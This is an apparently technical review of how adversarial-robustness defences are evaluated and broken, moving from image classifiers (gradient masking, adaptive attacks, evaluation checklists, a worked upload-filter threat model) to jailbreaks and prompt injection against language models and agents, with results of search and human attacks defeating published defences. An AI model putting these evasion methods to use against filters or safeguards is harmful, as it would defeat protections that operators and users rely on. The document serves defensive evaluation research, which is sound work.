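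Masking gradients is not enough to protect a model, because real attackers can use other methods. The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients deliberately, using a network whose output jumps at the slightest change to the input. It was built on the assumption that gradient attacks are always stronger than attacks that only send queries. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this is false for many models, including this one. The gradient at a single point of such a network is nearly meaningless, but an average over a wider area still shows which way to change the picture. They averaged over 20,000 random points around each picture, and accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%.

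### When a stronger attacker seems to do worse

The paper on thermometer encoding already contained evidence that its score was wrong. It reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attacker, but only 67% against adversarial examples transferred from another model. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a defence appears more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker.

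That can't be true of the defence itself. A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, including building the same substitute and submitting the same pictures. For the same pictures and the same epsilon,

accuracy against the best white-box attack ≤ accuracy against any transfer attack

The true white-box figure was therefore at most 67%, and the reported one was at least 13 points too high. Readers could see this without running a new attack. When a weaker attacker outperforms a stronger one, the evaluation of the stronger attacker is always incomplete, usually because the search got stuck.

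The same reasoning applies to other pairs of attackers. An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step, a larger epsilon should never make the defence more accurate, and a defence can't be more accurate against an untargeted attack than against a targeted one. Carlini and colleagues included several such comparisons in their 2019 checklist.

A very large epsilon makes an evaluation easy to check. If an attacker can change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn every picture into the same plain grey rectangle. A classifier has to give them all the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can get at most 10% right. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% at this epsilon, and the defence's designers took the curve as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy fell as epsilon rose. Tramèr and colleagues drew the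 opposite conclusion and found a chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing it and using a better-behaved loss brought accuracy below 20%, and repeated attempts with every possible target label brought it below 5%.

An evaluation can also be badly incomplete even when it shows no inversion. One of the thirteen defences was a detector that added random noise to a picture and rejected it if the network's output changed in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it caught 71% of attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the results. They then altered pictures until the network's raw scores matched those of a genuine picture from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the altered pictures.

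*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct check on the attack. The tester modifies the defended model slightly so that an adversarial example is certain to exist near each picture, then checks whether the attack finds it. If the attack misses these planted examples, its failure to find any in the original model is poor evidence that there are none. The check is demanding, and for four of the thirteen defences in that study, even the improved attack from a later re-test failed it.

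### What a proof can guarantee

Researchers would not need any of these checks if they could compute the worst change exactly, as they can for a linear classifier. Many image networks consist of units that either output zero or pass on a weighted sum of their inputs. For any fixed combination of active units, the network is linear and the worst change is easy to find. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a billion for 30 units and more than 10⁹⁰ for 300. Some methods can rule out many of these combinations, but the problem is NP-hard in general. Gilmer and colleagues warn that a field whose main score is this hard to compute may get "cycles of falsification", in which one paper reports a figure and a later one refutes it.

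Certified defences avoid this problem by proving a limit on the damage an attack can do, instead of searching for the worst case. In the linear example without rounding, an attacker with an epsilon of 0.05 can lower the score by at most 0.05, so the file's score of 0.08 stays above zero.

For a deep network, one method computes the range of values that each unit could take, layer by layer. These ranges are usually too wide because the method ignores how the units' values depend on each other. Suppose the final score is 0.15 + a − b, where a and b can each be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. The method computes a worst case of 0.15 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05, so it can't certify the input. But if a and b are always equal, the score is always 0.15 and no attack could succeed.

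Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no change can alter the result as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit is about 0.64. The system has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

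A certificate applies to one input, one norm and one epsilon. It guarantees that the label won't change under those conditions, but the label may have been wrong to begin with. It also doesn't cover attacks outside that threat model.

### How adaptive tests went wrong

The thirteen defences from 2020 had no such proofs, so their reported accuracy depended entirely on the attack used to test them. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not considered how to adapt it to their own. In other cases the attack was new but flawed.

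The simplest flaw was stopping too early. The designers of ensemble diversity ran their main attacks for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack little by little:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' attack, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
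| That attack repeated | 0% |

The first four improvements only changed settings or repeated the same attack. The added attack starts from a picture the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original, so it doesn't get stuck in the same places. The designers had also used several attacks, but most were close variants of one another and tended to fail together.

Some defences failed when retested because the original tests had attacked only part of the system. One defence compressed each picture before classifying it. Its designers made adversarial examples for the classifier alone, then checked whether compression undid them. It usually did, because the attack did not account for compression. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression step and the classifier together, they had to change about 15 pixels of a handwritten digit to fool the system, the same number as for an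 undefended network.

A poor loss function was harder to spot. In one defence, an ordinary classifier chooses a label, and a detector trained for that label then accepts or rejects the picture. Tramèr and colleagues expected this defence to hold, since its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The designers tested it with an attack that first made the classifier choose a wrong label, then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong labels. If the classifier now labels a picture of a dog "cat", only the cat detector decides whether the picture is accepted. But if the truck detector has a higher score, the attack uses the rest of its allowance to raise that score instead.

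Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong label, made the classifier choose it, and then raised the score of that label's detector. They did this for every wrong label and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. They can't prove that 11% is the true figure, but doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

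The last flaw was testing with needlessly complex attacks. One detector accepted a picture only if random noise did not change the network's output much and an attack could change the label in a few steps. The first check catches pictures that are only just misclassified, and the second catches pictures that are misclassified with unnatural confidence. The designers tried to fool the classifier and both checks with a single formula of four terms. One term in such a formula can easily outweigh the others, and it is hard to tell why the attack fails.

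Tramèr and colleagues replaced the attack with a much simpler one. They made a confidently misclassified picture and blended it in equal parts with the original. If the blend was still too confident, they moved it towards the original, and if it was too sensitive to noise, they moved it away. They halved the distance each time until both checks passed. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

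### Can software design the attack?

From these cases, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argue that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. The rounding classifier, for example, completely stops the fast gradient sign method but fails one time in eight against an attacker who tosses coins. They also had some evidence from AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. Its developers had run it on four of the same defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to detectors.

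This is a strong argument against relying on any fixed program, and the people who broke the thirteen defences didn't use one. They read the code, guessed at a weakness, wrote an attack and revised it when it failed. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to break most image defences was for a person to write and run some code. Researchers can test separately whether software can write the attacks instead.

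Two of the researchers behind the 2020 paper later helped to build such a test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to break 75 implementations of image defences. The researchers narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 that proposed reasonably different defences and had public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after a few hours' work on each implementation. That left 51 implementations from 46 papers, and the researchers added 24 simplified ones from a Google course on evaluating defences.

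For each defence, the agent gets the code, a working version of the model, 1,000 pictures and a limit, epsilon, on how much it can change each picture. It can also get the paper, though this didn't help in early experiments. The agent has to return altered pictures within the limit, and a program then measures the model's accuracy on them. The defence counts as broken if accuracy is less than half of what it was on the unaltered pictures.

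General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers therefore built an agent that works in four stages: get the model running, make it possible to compute gradients, try a single gradient step, and extend this to many steps. The first two rows of the table show its results from the original March 2025 version of the paper, and the other rows come from the July 2025 conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

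| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

(The March version also gives 17% in one place for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real defences.)

The simplified defences use ideas from the research literature, so the gap between the columns comes largely from the state of the code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. In 29 of its 40 failures, it never obtained a gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow, mainly because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. But when an agent ran into masked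 gradients at the last stage, it never found a way round them, and Tramèr and colleagues had said that this part of the work needs judgement.

It is also hard to tell how close the scores are to the highest possible, because some defences really are robust to a degree, and even a perfect attack might not bring their accuracy below half. For example, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* would count as broken only if its robust accuracy were below 46.8% instead of 75.3%. The scores could also be inflated, because published attacks on some of the defences may have been in the agents' training data. The researchers doubt that this helped much, because giving an agent the attack paper didn't significantly improve its success rate.

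Even so, agents had broken more than a third of the real defences by July 2025, so software can design at least some adaptive attacks. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that such automated research should be the minimum for testing any defence. Using it as a minimum is compatible with the view of Tramèr and colleagues that no tool can evaluate a defence comprehensively. An agent's failure to break a defence is especially weak evidence of robustness if the agent never got the code to run.

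## What must a fair evaluation contain?

Researchers who had broken defences wrote much of the advice on testing them. Athalye and colleagues and Gilmer and colleagues published recommendations in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues turned the technical part into a checklist in 2019. Apruzzese and colleagues added demands about whole systems and costs in 2022. The recommendations overlap considerably and rarely conflict, so one sequence of steps covers most of them.

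Carlini and colleagues warned against following their checklist blindly. They thought some worthless defences would pass every item, and they knew that adversarial training, one of the strongest defences of the time, failed at least one. They included each item because it would have exposed a mistake in several published evaluations.

### The steps in order

1. Name a real system and somebody who attacks it, or plausibly would. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley that coped with deliberately misspelled words. It still made errors, but spammers were using that trick at the time, so the filter solved a real problem.
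2. State the attacker's goal, starting point and action space. If any banned picture will do, the test has to allow for an attacker who picks the easiest one. If the limit is an l_p norm, explain why this attacker would respect it.
3. Go through the system component by component. For each one, state what the attacker knows, whether they can read or alter it, what output they see and what the access costs them.
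4. Make a claim that an experiment could refute. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy when the attacker has full access and may change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Attack the finished defence with attacks designed for it. If the designers then change the defence, they have to design the attack again. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack to the final run on test data in ordinary machine learning.
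6. Report how much accuracy the defence costs when nobody attacks, and explain why attacks are common or harmful enough to justify the loss. For a detector, plot the share of attacks it catches against the share of ordinary inputs it rejects.
7. Publish the code and the trained model.

The last step, releasing the code and model, saves other people much work. Only four of the nine defences from 2018 had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues re-tested them. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a single command that runs the whole defence on one input, and for the same model that produced the published numbers. The second request matters because designers can otherwise reply that outsiders attacked a different model from the one in the paper, as the designers of logit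 pairing could.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 security papers and found that 51% came with public code. They suspect that some researchers withhold code because they fear criticism, and they recommend a "just culture", which treats mistakes as something to learn from rather than grounds for blame. Outsiders found some of the flaws in DeepSec, a platform for evaluating defences, because its developers had published the code. Re-tests by outsiders were rare in 2019, when Carlini and colleagues counted about one for every ten papers that proposed a defence.

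### Rules for the attacking side

An attack paper makes a claim too, usually that a defence doesn't work. Carlini and colleagues accept this only if the attack stays inside the threat model that the defence's designers stated. Their example is a defence that promises to resist changes with an l_2 norm of up to 1.5. Suppose an attacker finds errors by changing each colour value by up to 0.1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the l_2 norm of such a change can be as large as

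0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5

This is more than three times the limit, so the errors may not refute the promise. An attacker who changed no value by more than 0.027 would always stay within the limit, and any resulting error would refute the promise.

An attack larger than a defence's stated limit still shows how useful the defence is, even though it doesn't refute the defence's claim. For example, redrawn digit backgrounds defeated the MNIST defence outside its stated limit. A designer can fairly object when an attacker ignores the limits of a modest claim, but a reviewer can still fairly judge that claim too modest to be useful.

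Attackers can also make a result more convincing by choosing a harder task. Some ImageNet classes are so similar that an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman. Athalye and colleagues therefore used targeted attacks with randomly chosen labels on ImageNet, though they expect defenders to resist untargeted attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues ask researchers who propose attacks to think like real attackers. If a defender could stop an attack with a simple rule after its first success, few attackers would bother to launch it.

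### Is the attack working?

Some of the technical checks compare a stronger attacker with a weaker one. This kind of comparison had already cast doubt on the score for thermometer encoding. Other checks run the attack in settings where it should succeed.

| Check | Expected result | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Raise epsilon step by step | Success never falls | The search gets stuck |
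| Remove the limit on changes | Success reaches 100% | The attack doesn't suit this defence |
| Double the number of steps | Success stays the same | The attack stopped too early |
| Compare many steps with one | Many steps do better | The search gets stuck |
| Try attacks without gradients | They do worse than gradient attacks | Gradient masking |
| Transfer attacks from a similar model | They do worse than white-box attacks | Gradient masking |
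| Try 100,000 random changes within the limit | They find nothing that the attack missed | The search is weak |
| Fix the defence's random choices | The attack succeeds | The attack is faulty, whatever the randomness adds |
| Remove the defence but keep any other changes to the model | The attack succeeds | Something other than the defence blocks the attack |
| Run a new attack on a model with known weaknesses | The attack succeeds | The new attack may never work |

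A curve of accuracy against epsilon covers the first two checks. The curve should extend to an epsilon at which the attack always succeeds, because an attacker with no limit could replace the picture with one from another class.

The curve also prevents misleading comparisons between attacks. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, built 576 attacks by recombining parts of known ones. On handwritten digits, two of the known attacks, DeepFool and FAB, reduced accuracy sharply with hardly any change to the picture, but never quite got it below 1%. Both would fail in a ranking by the smallest change that brings accuracy below 1%, although their curves were clearly better than those of most other attacks.

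The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. At the usual limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Attacks without gradients can take more than 100,000 queries, and researchers have found that even gradient searches sometimes need a million steps. Carlini and colleagues also recommend starting from at least ten random points near the original picture.

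Attacks that don't use gradients are mainly useful for detecting gradient masking. Some need the model's scores, so testers should include at least one that uses only its labels. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the results image by image. If the gradient-free attack often succeeds on images where the gradient attack fails, there is a problem with the gradient attack, even if it does better on average. When they wrote, gradient-free attacks did poorly against defences that make random choices, so their failure on such a defence was not reassuring.

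For a transfer attack, the substitute model should be as similar as possible to the defended model and be trained on the same data. The same network without the defence is a good choice, because its gradients work normally. Testers should also try several kinds of attack, especially if the defence uses adversarial training, because the model may have learned to resist only the attack it was trained on.

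### Counting the best attack on each input

Testers who run several attacks have to combine the results, and Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. both recommend doing this input by input. Suppose a model classifies ten pictures correctly. One attack makes it err on pictures 1 to 5, so its accuracy under that attack is 50%. Another makes it err on pictures 4 to 9, so its accuracy under that one is 40%. A paper that reports only the stronger attack gives a robust accuracy of 40%. But the model withstands both attacks only on picture 10, so its accuracy against an attacker who can use either one is 10%.

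attack by attack: the minimum over attacks of [ the share of inputs the model gets right ] = 40%

input by input: the share of inputs the model gets right under every attack = 10%

The second figure can never be higher than the first. Carlini and colleagues say the two are often close in practice, but they prefer the second partly because it settles some pointless disputes. If one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y, the separate results don't show which is more robust, but the combined figure does, provided both defences have the same threat model.

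This way of counting suits an attacker who can find out which attack works before submitting a picture, for example because they have a copy of the model. An attacker who gets a single try at each picture and can't check beforehand has to choose one attack. In the example, the best choice is the second, which succeeds on 60% of the pictures, not 90%. When the threat model limits the number of tries, testers should divide those tries among the attacks instead of giving each attack the full number.

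### Can testers trust the attack programs?

Most researchers take their attacks from public software libraries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and from the inventors' own code. The attacks were run on five CIFAR-10 models and up to four ImageNet models, mostly with default settings. Each attack could make up to 2,000 passes through the model per picture, including both passes that compute an output and passes that compute a gradient.

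They scored each attack against an imaginary best one, which uses the smallest successful change that any attack found for each picture. The score compares the areas under the two curves of accuracy against epsilon:

score = (box − area under the attack's curve) / (box − area under the best curve)

The box is the model's clean accuracy multiplied by the epsilon at which the best curve reaches zero. If the box is 0.09, the area under the best curve is 0.04, and the area under the attack's curve is 0.05, then the score is 0.04 / 0.05, or 80%.

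The same attack could score very differently in different software. The table shows three cases for APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and is part of AutoAttack.

| Test | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_1 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART library) |
| ImageNet, l_2 | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) |
| ImageNet, l_∞ | 97% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) |

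In the first case, the ART version starts from five random points instead of the original's one. This should make it stronger, but it used up its 2,000 passes before it could look for smaller changes. The low score is partly a result of that cap, and the gap might shrink if the attack ran longer. On ImageNet, the researchers noticed that the two versions used different loss functions. The inventors' original code did worse there, so choosing the original isn't a safe rule either.

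Some attack programs would have failed the simplest check in the list. The BB attack in the Foolbox library succeeded on only 38–43% of CIFAR-10 pictures, even with no limit on the size of the change. Coding errors also made some attacks crash, for instance when a picture's label had an unexpected number.

No single attack was best on every image, so a good test needs several. Sheatsley and colleagues reached the same conclusion after finding that none of their 576 attacks was best at every perturbation size. The ranking of attacks also changed considerably between norms, so an attack that works well in one threat model may be a poor choice in another.

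These faults matter more when a product's approval depends on the tests. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) mention the EU's AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and warn that a certificate based on a weak attack may be invalid. They advise testers to check an attack's code before relying on it.

### Should effort have a limit?

A threat model should limit an attacker's effort only in ways the defender can enforce, which rules out most limits on computing time. Carlini and colleagues could think of few realistic attackers who can run 100 steps but not 1,000. AttackBench caps attacks at 2,000 passes through the model to compare them fairly, not to represent a real attacker, so people testing a defence should continue past the cap if they are still finding errors.

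Sheatsley and colleagues would include time in the attacker's budget, because an attack that takes days is little use against a system that works in real time. They measure the cost of an adversarial example as

cost = ‖δ‖ₚ + θ × computing time

where θ is how much the attacker cares about time compared with the size of the change. On handwritten digits, raising θ from 0 to 2 changed the ranking of attacks considerably in the l_0 norm but hardly at all in the l_∞ norm. The formula needs an exchange rate between seconds and pixel changes, and it isn't clear how anyone would work one out for a real attacker. Reporting the two separately avoids the problem.

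Queries have a similar difficulty, because some cost the attacker far more than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a site doesn't mind harmless uploads but may suspend an account over a banned one. They count refused queries separately:

cost = all queries × basic cost + refused queries × extra cost of a refusal

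In existing attacks that use only the classifier's labels, at least half of the queries would be refused. The HopSkipJump attack needed a median of 3,591 queries to fool an ImageNet classifier within 8/255, and the classifier still gave the label the attacker wanted to avoid on 1,789 of them. RayS, a more efficient attack, needed a median of 328 queries, of which 244 still received that label.

An attacker can reduce the number of refused queries by making more accepted ones. Suppose the attacker wants to find, to the nearest thousandth, how far to alter a picture before the filter accepts it. Halving the range each time takes about ten queries, roughly half of them refused. Starting from an accepted version and moving back one step at a time takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is refused. With two refusals, 45 queries are enough. Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to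 reduce the refused queries in RayS by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while the accepted ones increased by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. They recommend that papers report both numbers, so that readers can weigh the two for their own system.

Human effort is harder to measure. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating how long an attack's code took to write, for example from the dated record of changes to it, though they admit that this is imperfect. Such estimates will also become outdated as AI agents take over the work, as they did in *Claudini*, where nobody supervised each round.

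Effort that the defender can't cap is still worth reporting, but a defence shouldn't get credit for an attack that its testers ended early.

### Changes that no formula describes

The methods above need a precise description of what the attacker may do, but nobody has a formula for "any picture that still clearly shows this person". As a substitute, Gilmer and colleagues suggest listing families of changes that preserve the content, such as crops, rotations, added lines and new backgrounds. The designers train the model on some of these families, and the testers hold back at least one to measure how well the model handles a kind of change it was not trained on.

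Average performance on a hidden family of changes is much easier to measure than robustness within epsilon. Testers can draw random changes from the family and average the results, and the estimate becomes more accurate as they draw more. They don't have to search for the worst case, so nobody can later overturn the figure with a better search. Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend testing defences that claim to improve robustness in general on random rotations and shifts, common kinds of image damage, and noise, as long as the designers haven't trained on them.

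However, an average error rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can choose among inputs. If a filter misses 2% of random crops of banned pictures, someone who can try 100 random crops of one picture has up to an 87% chance of getting one through. The chance is lower if the filter catches some pictures however they are cropped. An attacker can also design a change to the picture instead of choosing one at random.

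The choice of families also limits what a test can show. A model can become very good at a kind of change it has trained on. For example, networks trained on CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out bots, can read them better than people can. Once a hidden family becomes public, designers can train on it, so testers need a new one. Attackers can also use changes that aren't on the testers' list. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Measured by the worst result over all the attacks, robustness was below random guessing.

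### A worked example: screening uploaded pictures

A hypothetical social network uses a filter to screen uploads for explicit pictures. Uploaders see only "accepted" or "refused". A new account gets five uploads, whether accepted or refused, and then has to wait until a moderator has reviewed it.

The threat model describes one attacker, who wants to humiliate a particular person by publishing an explicit picture of them. The attacker has 20 such pictures and needs only one to get through. That picture must still clearly show the person, but it can be cropped, discoloured or covered in scribbles. The attacker is willing to spend an evening on this and may have downloaded a public model that detects explicit pictures.

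| Component | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on attempts | The rule | Open more accounts | $2 per account |
| Resizing and compression | That they happen, but not the settings | Upload any picture file | None |
| Classifier | Its purpose, but not its weights | See "accepted" or "refused" | One attempt |
| Reports and moderators | That they exist | Nothing | Losing the account |

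The site claims that an attacker of this kind with one account succeeds at most 10% of the time, and that the filter refuses at most 1% of ordinary pictures.

Testers should begin with unaltered pictures. If the filter misses 3% of explicit pictures and the misses are independent, an attacker who uploads five different ones has a 14% chance of success (1 − 0.97⁵). The first claim would then be false even without any editing. To keep the chance below 10%, the filter could miss at most about 2%. Pictures of the same person in the same room probably pass or fail together, which lowers the attacker's chance, so testers should use realistic sets of pictures rather than rely on this formula.

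Next, volunteers with an ordinary photo editor get five attempts each, using pictures of adults who have agreed to take part. Other people judge whether each altered picture still shows the person. Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across handwritten digits and needed a median of six tries to succeed. If lines worked as well here, and each try had the same chance of success, 44% of the volunteers would succeed within five. Even if nobody succeeds, the site needs at least 29 volunteers to support its claim, because if the true success rate were 10%, 28 volunteers in a row would still fail more than 5% of the time.

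A transfer attack comes third. Someone who knows machine learning alters pictures until they fool several public models, then submits the best five. Limiting attempts gives little protection against any transfer attack. The public models should include the one that the site started from, if there is one.

The testers can then try an attack that learns from the site's replies. Debenedetti and colleagues measured a median of 328 queries for RayS, which would require 66 accounts, or $132 at $2 each. HopSkipJump would require 719 accounts, or $1,438. This attacker might need fewer, because those figures come from attacks limited to 8/255. If the site counted only refused uploads, ordinary RayS would need 49 accounts, and the version that avoids refusals would need between 20 and 24.

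This would not refute the site's first claim, which covers a single account, but it would still be an important finding, since $132 may not deter someone with a grudge. The site should either extend the claim to many accounts or show that it can recognise when one person is using them.

Finally, the testers run a white-box attack. The threat model doesn't give the attacker the weights, so this result doesn't count against the claim either. It shows what would happen if the weights leaked, and it is a check on the other tests. If the white-box attack succeeds less often than the transfer attack, the white-box attack is faulty.

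To get an overall figure, the testers give each simulated attacker five attempts in total. One attacker might upload an unaltered picture, two edited by hand and two made with a public model. The testers try several mixtures and report the most successful, along with the hours and money each mixture took.

### Defences outside the classifier

Gilmer and colleagues point out that designers can protect a system without making the classifier itself secure. A voice assistant can signal whenever it receives a command, so that users notice hidden ones. Apple's face recognition is harder to fool because it uses more than an ordinary picture. A social network might ban people the first time they try to upload pornography, and user reports can make a weak classifier acceptable.

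An evaluation should compare the benefits and drawbacks of such measures with those of a better classifier. If the imaginary site banned new accounts after the first refusal, an attacker who relied on the filter's 3% miss rate would have a 3% chance with each account, instead of 14% over five uploads. But the filter also refuses 1% of ordinary pictures, so about 5% of honest newcomers would lose their accounts within five uploads.

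A gentler option is to send new accounts to a moderator after two uploads instead of five. This would reduce the attacker's chance to about 6%, slightly lower than the 7% from halving the filter's miss rate. Nobody would lose an account by mistake, but moderators would have to review new accounts sooner, including those of people who upload only a few pictures.

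## Do the same rules work for language models?

Attackers of language models don't face a limit like epsilon. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon can type anything, at any length and in any language. Some advice from image research still applies, especially that testers should design their attack for the specific defence they are testing. But several tools that made image defences easy to measure don't work on text, and researchers disagree about what should replace them.

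### What changes

Limiting how much an attacker can change a picture keeps the right answer the same. Without that limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be correct to output "dog". For language models, Rando and colleagues point out that a rule such as "never explain how to build a bomb" applies whatever the user types. The attacker has no original input to stay close to, so a limit on distance doesn't apply.

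Scoring attacks also gets harder. A program can check whether a classifier's label is wrong, but nobody has a formal test for a harmful reply. Even people struggle, since a non-expert can't tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Some apparent successes are trivial, for example when the model only repeats harmful text that the user supplied.

The system under test may also change. Companies update their chatbots and the filters around them without announcing it, so a second team that repeats an experiment may be testing a different product.

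Attackers who can download a model's weights can also retrain it. Retraining an image classifier would be a pointless attack, because anyone can train a classifier that performs badly. But someone who wants dangerous information from a language model doesn't care if retraining makes it worse at everything else.

### Attacks by the user and attacks on the user

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Somebody else plants text in a web page, email or file, hoping that an agent (a model that can take actions such as sending messages) will read it and obey. The two attackers need separate threat models:

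| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | A third party |
| Goal | A reply that the developer forbids | An action the user didn't ask for, such as sending out private data |
| Usual knowledge | The model's replies, but not its weights or hidden instructions | Perhaps the user's task and the defence, but often not the agent's replies |
| What they can change | The user's side of the conversation | Part of what the agent reads |

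*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) gives a typical threat model for jailbreaks. The attacker can send any text, read the replies and try again, but can't see the weights, training data or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). An attack succeeds if a judge (a program that grades replies) labels the reply harmful or partly harmful.

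Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking, because a tester can check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. But the attacker usually gets less feedback. A jailbreaker sees each reply and can adjust the next attempt, while someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn whether an agent followed them, unless they can practise on their own agent.

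The terms aren't entirely settled. OpenAI's researchers also use "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override a developer's instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak by the division above.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

In October 2025, fourteen researchers reported attacks on twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had earlier broken many image defences. The twelve defences used four approaches:

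- **Prompting.** Three add instructions or markings to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text.
- **Training.** Three train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Four use a separate model to screen what goes in or comes out.
- **Secrets.** Two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. One of them asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads a suspicious text, and rejects the text if the model fails.

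The attacks also came in four families. Gradient attacks adapt the methods used on images. In reinforcement learning attacks, a language model proposes attacks and is trained with rewards for the ones that score well. In search attacks, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, and a second model grades the results. In the fourth family, people devised the attacks, and more than 500 of them entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to beat each defence.

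Ten of the twelve defences let through at least 90% of attacks on at least one model, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For one defence, the rate rose from the reported 2% to 96%. The exceptions were PIGuard, a filter that let through 71% of attacks, and the secret-key defence, which the researchers measured differently. Against that defence, they got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

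The next table covers the defences the researchers added to an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test, AgentDojo, simulates office work such as handling email and booking travel. The fixed attack uses a standard template, and the search attack could make up to 800 queries.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries when it succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
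|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

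PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work would probably need loosening before anyone could use it, and might then stop fewer attacks.

At least one person succeeded at every challenge in the contest. People and the search program both attempted the same 29 scenarios. The people together succeeded on all 29 and the program on 69%, but this compares a crowd with a single run of one program. Three participants each attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

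### Why lists of old attacks misled

Many of the original evaluations had replayed a fixed collection of known attacks, which can make a useless defence appear perfectly secure. For example, when GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, had no defence, the fixed template never succeeded against it, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time.

Designers also tend to build defences around known attacks, by training on them or tuning a prompt against them. A good score on those attacks then shows mainly that the defence has learned them. The same thing happened with image classifiers trained on adversarial examples made in advance.

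Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on their own defence in *TriShieldRAG*. The defence protects systems that look up documents before answering a question, where an attacker can plant documents containing a false answer. It screens documents as they arrive, ranks them by trustworthiness when a question comes in, and has three different language models vote on the answer.

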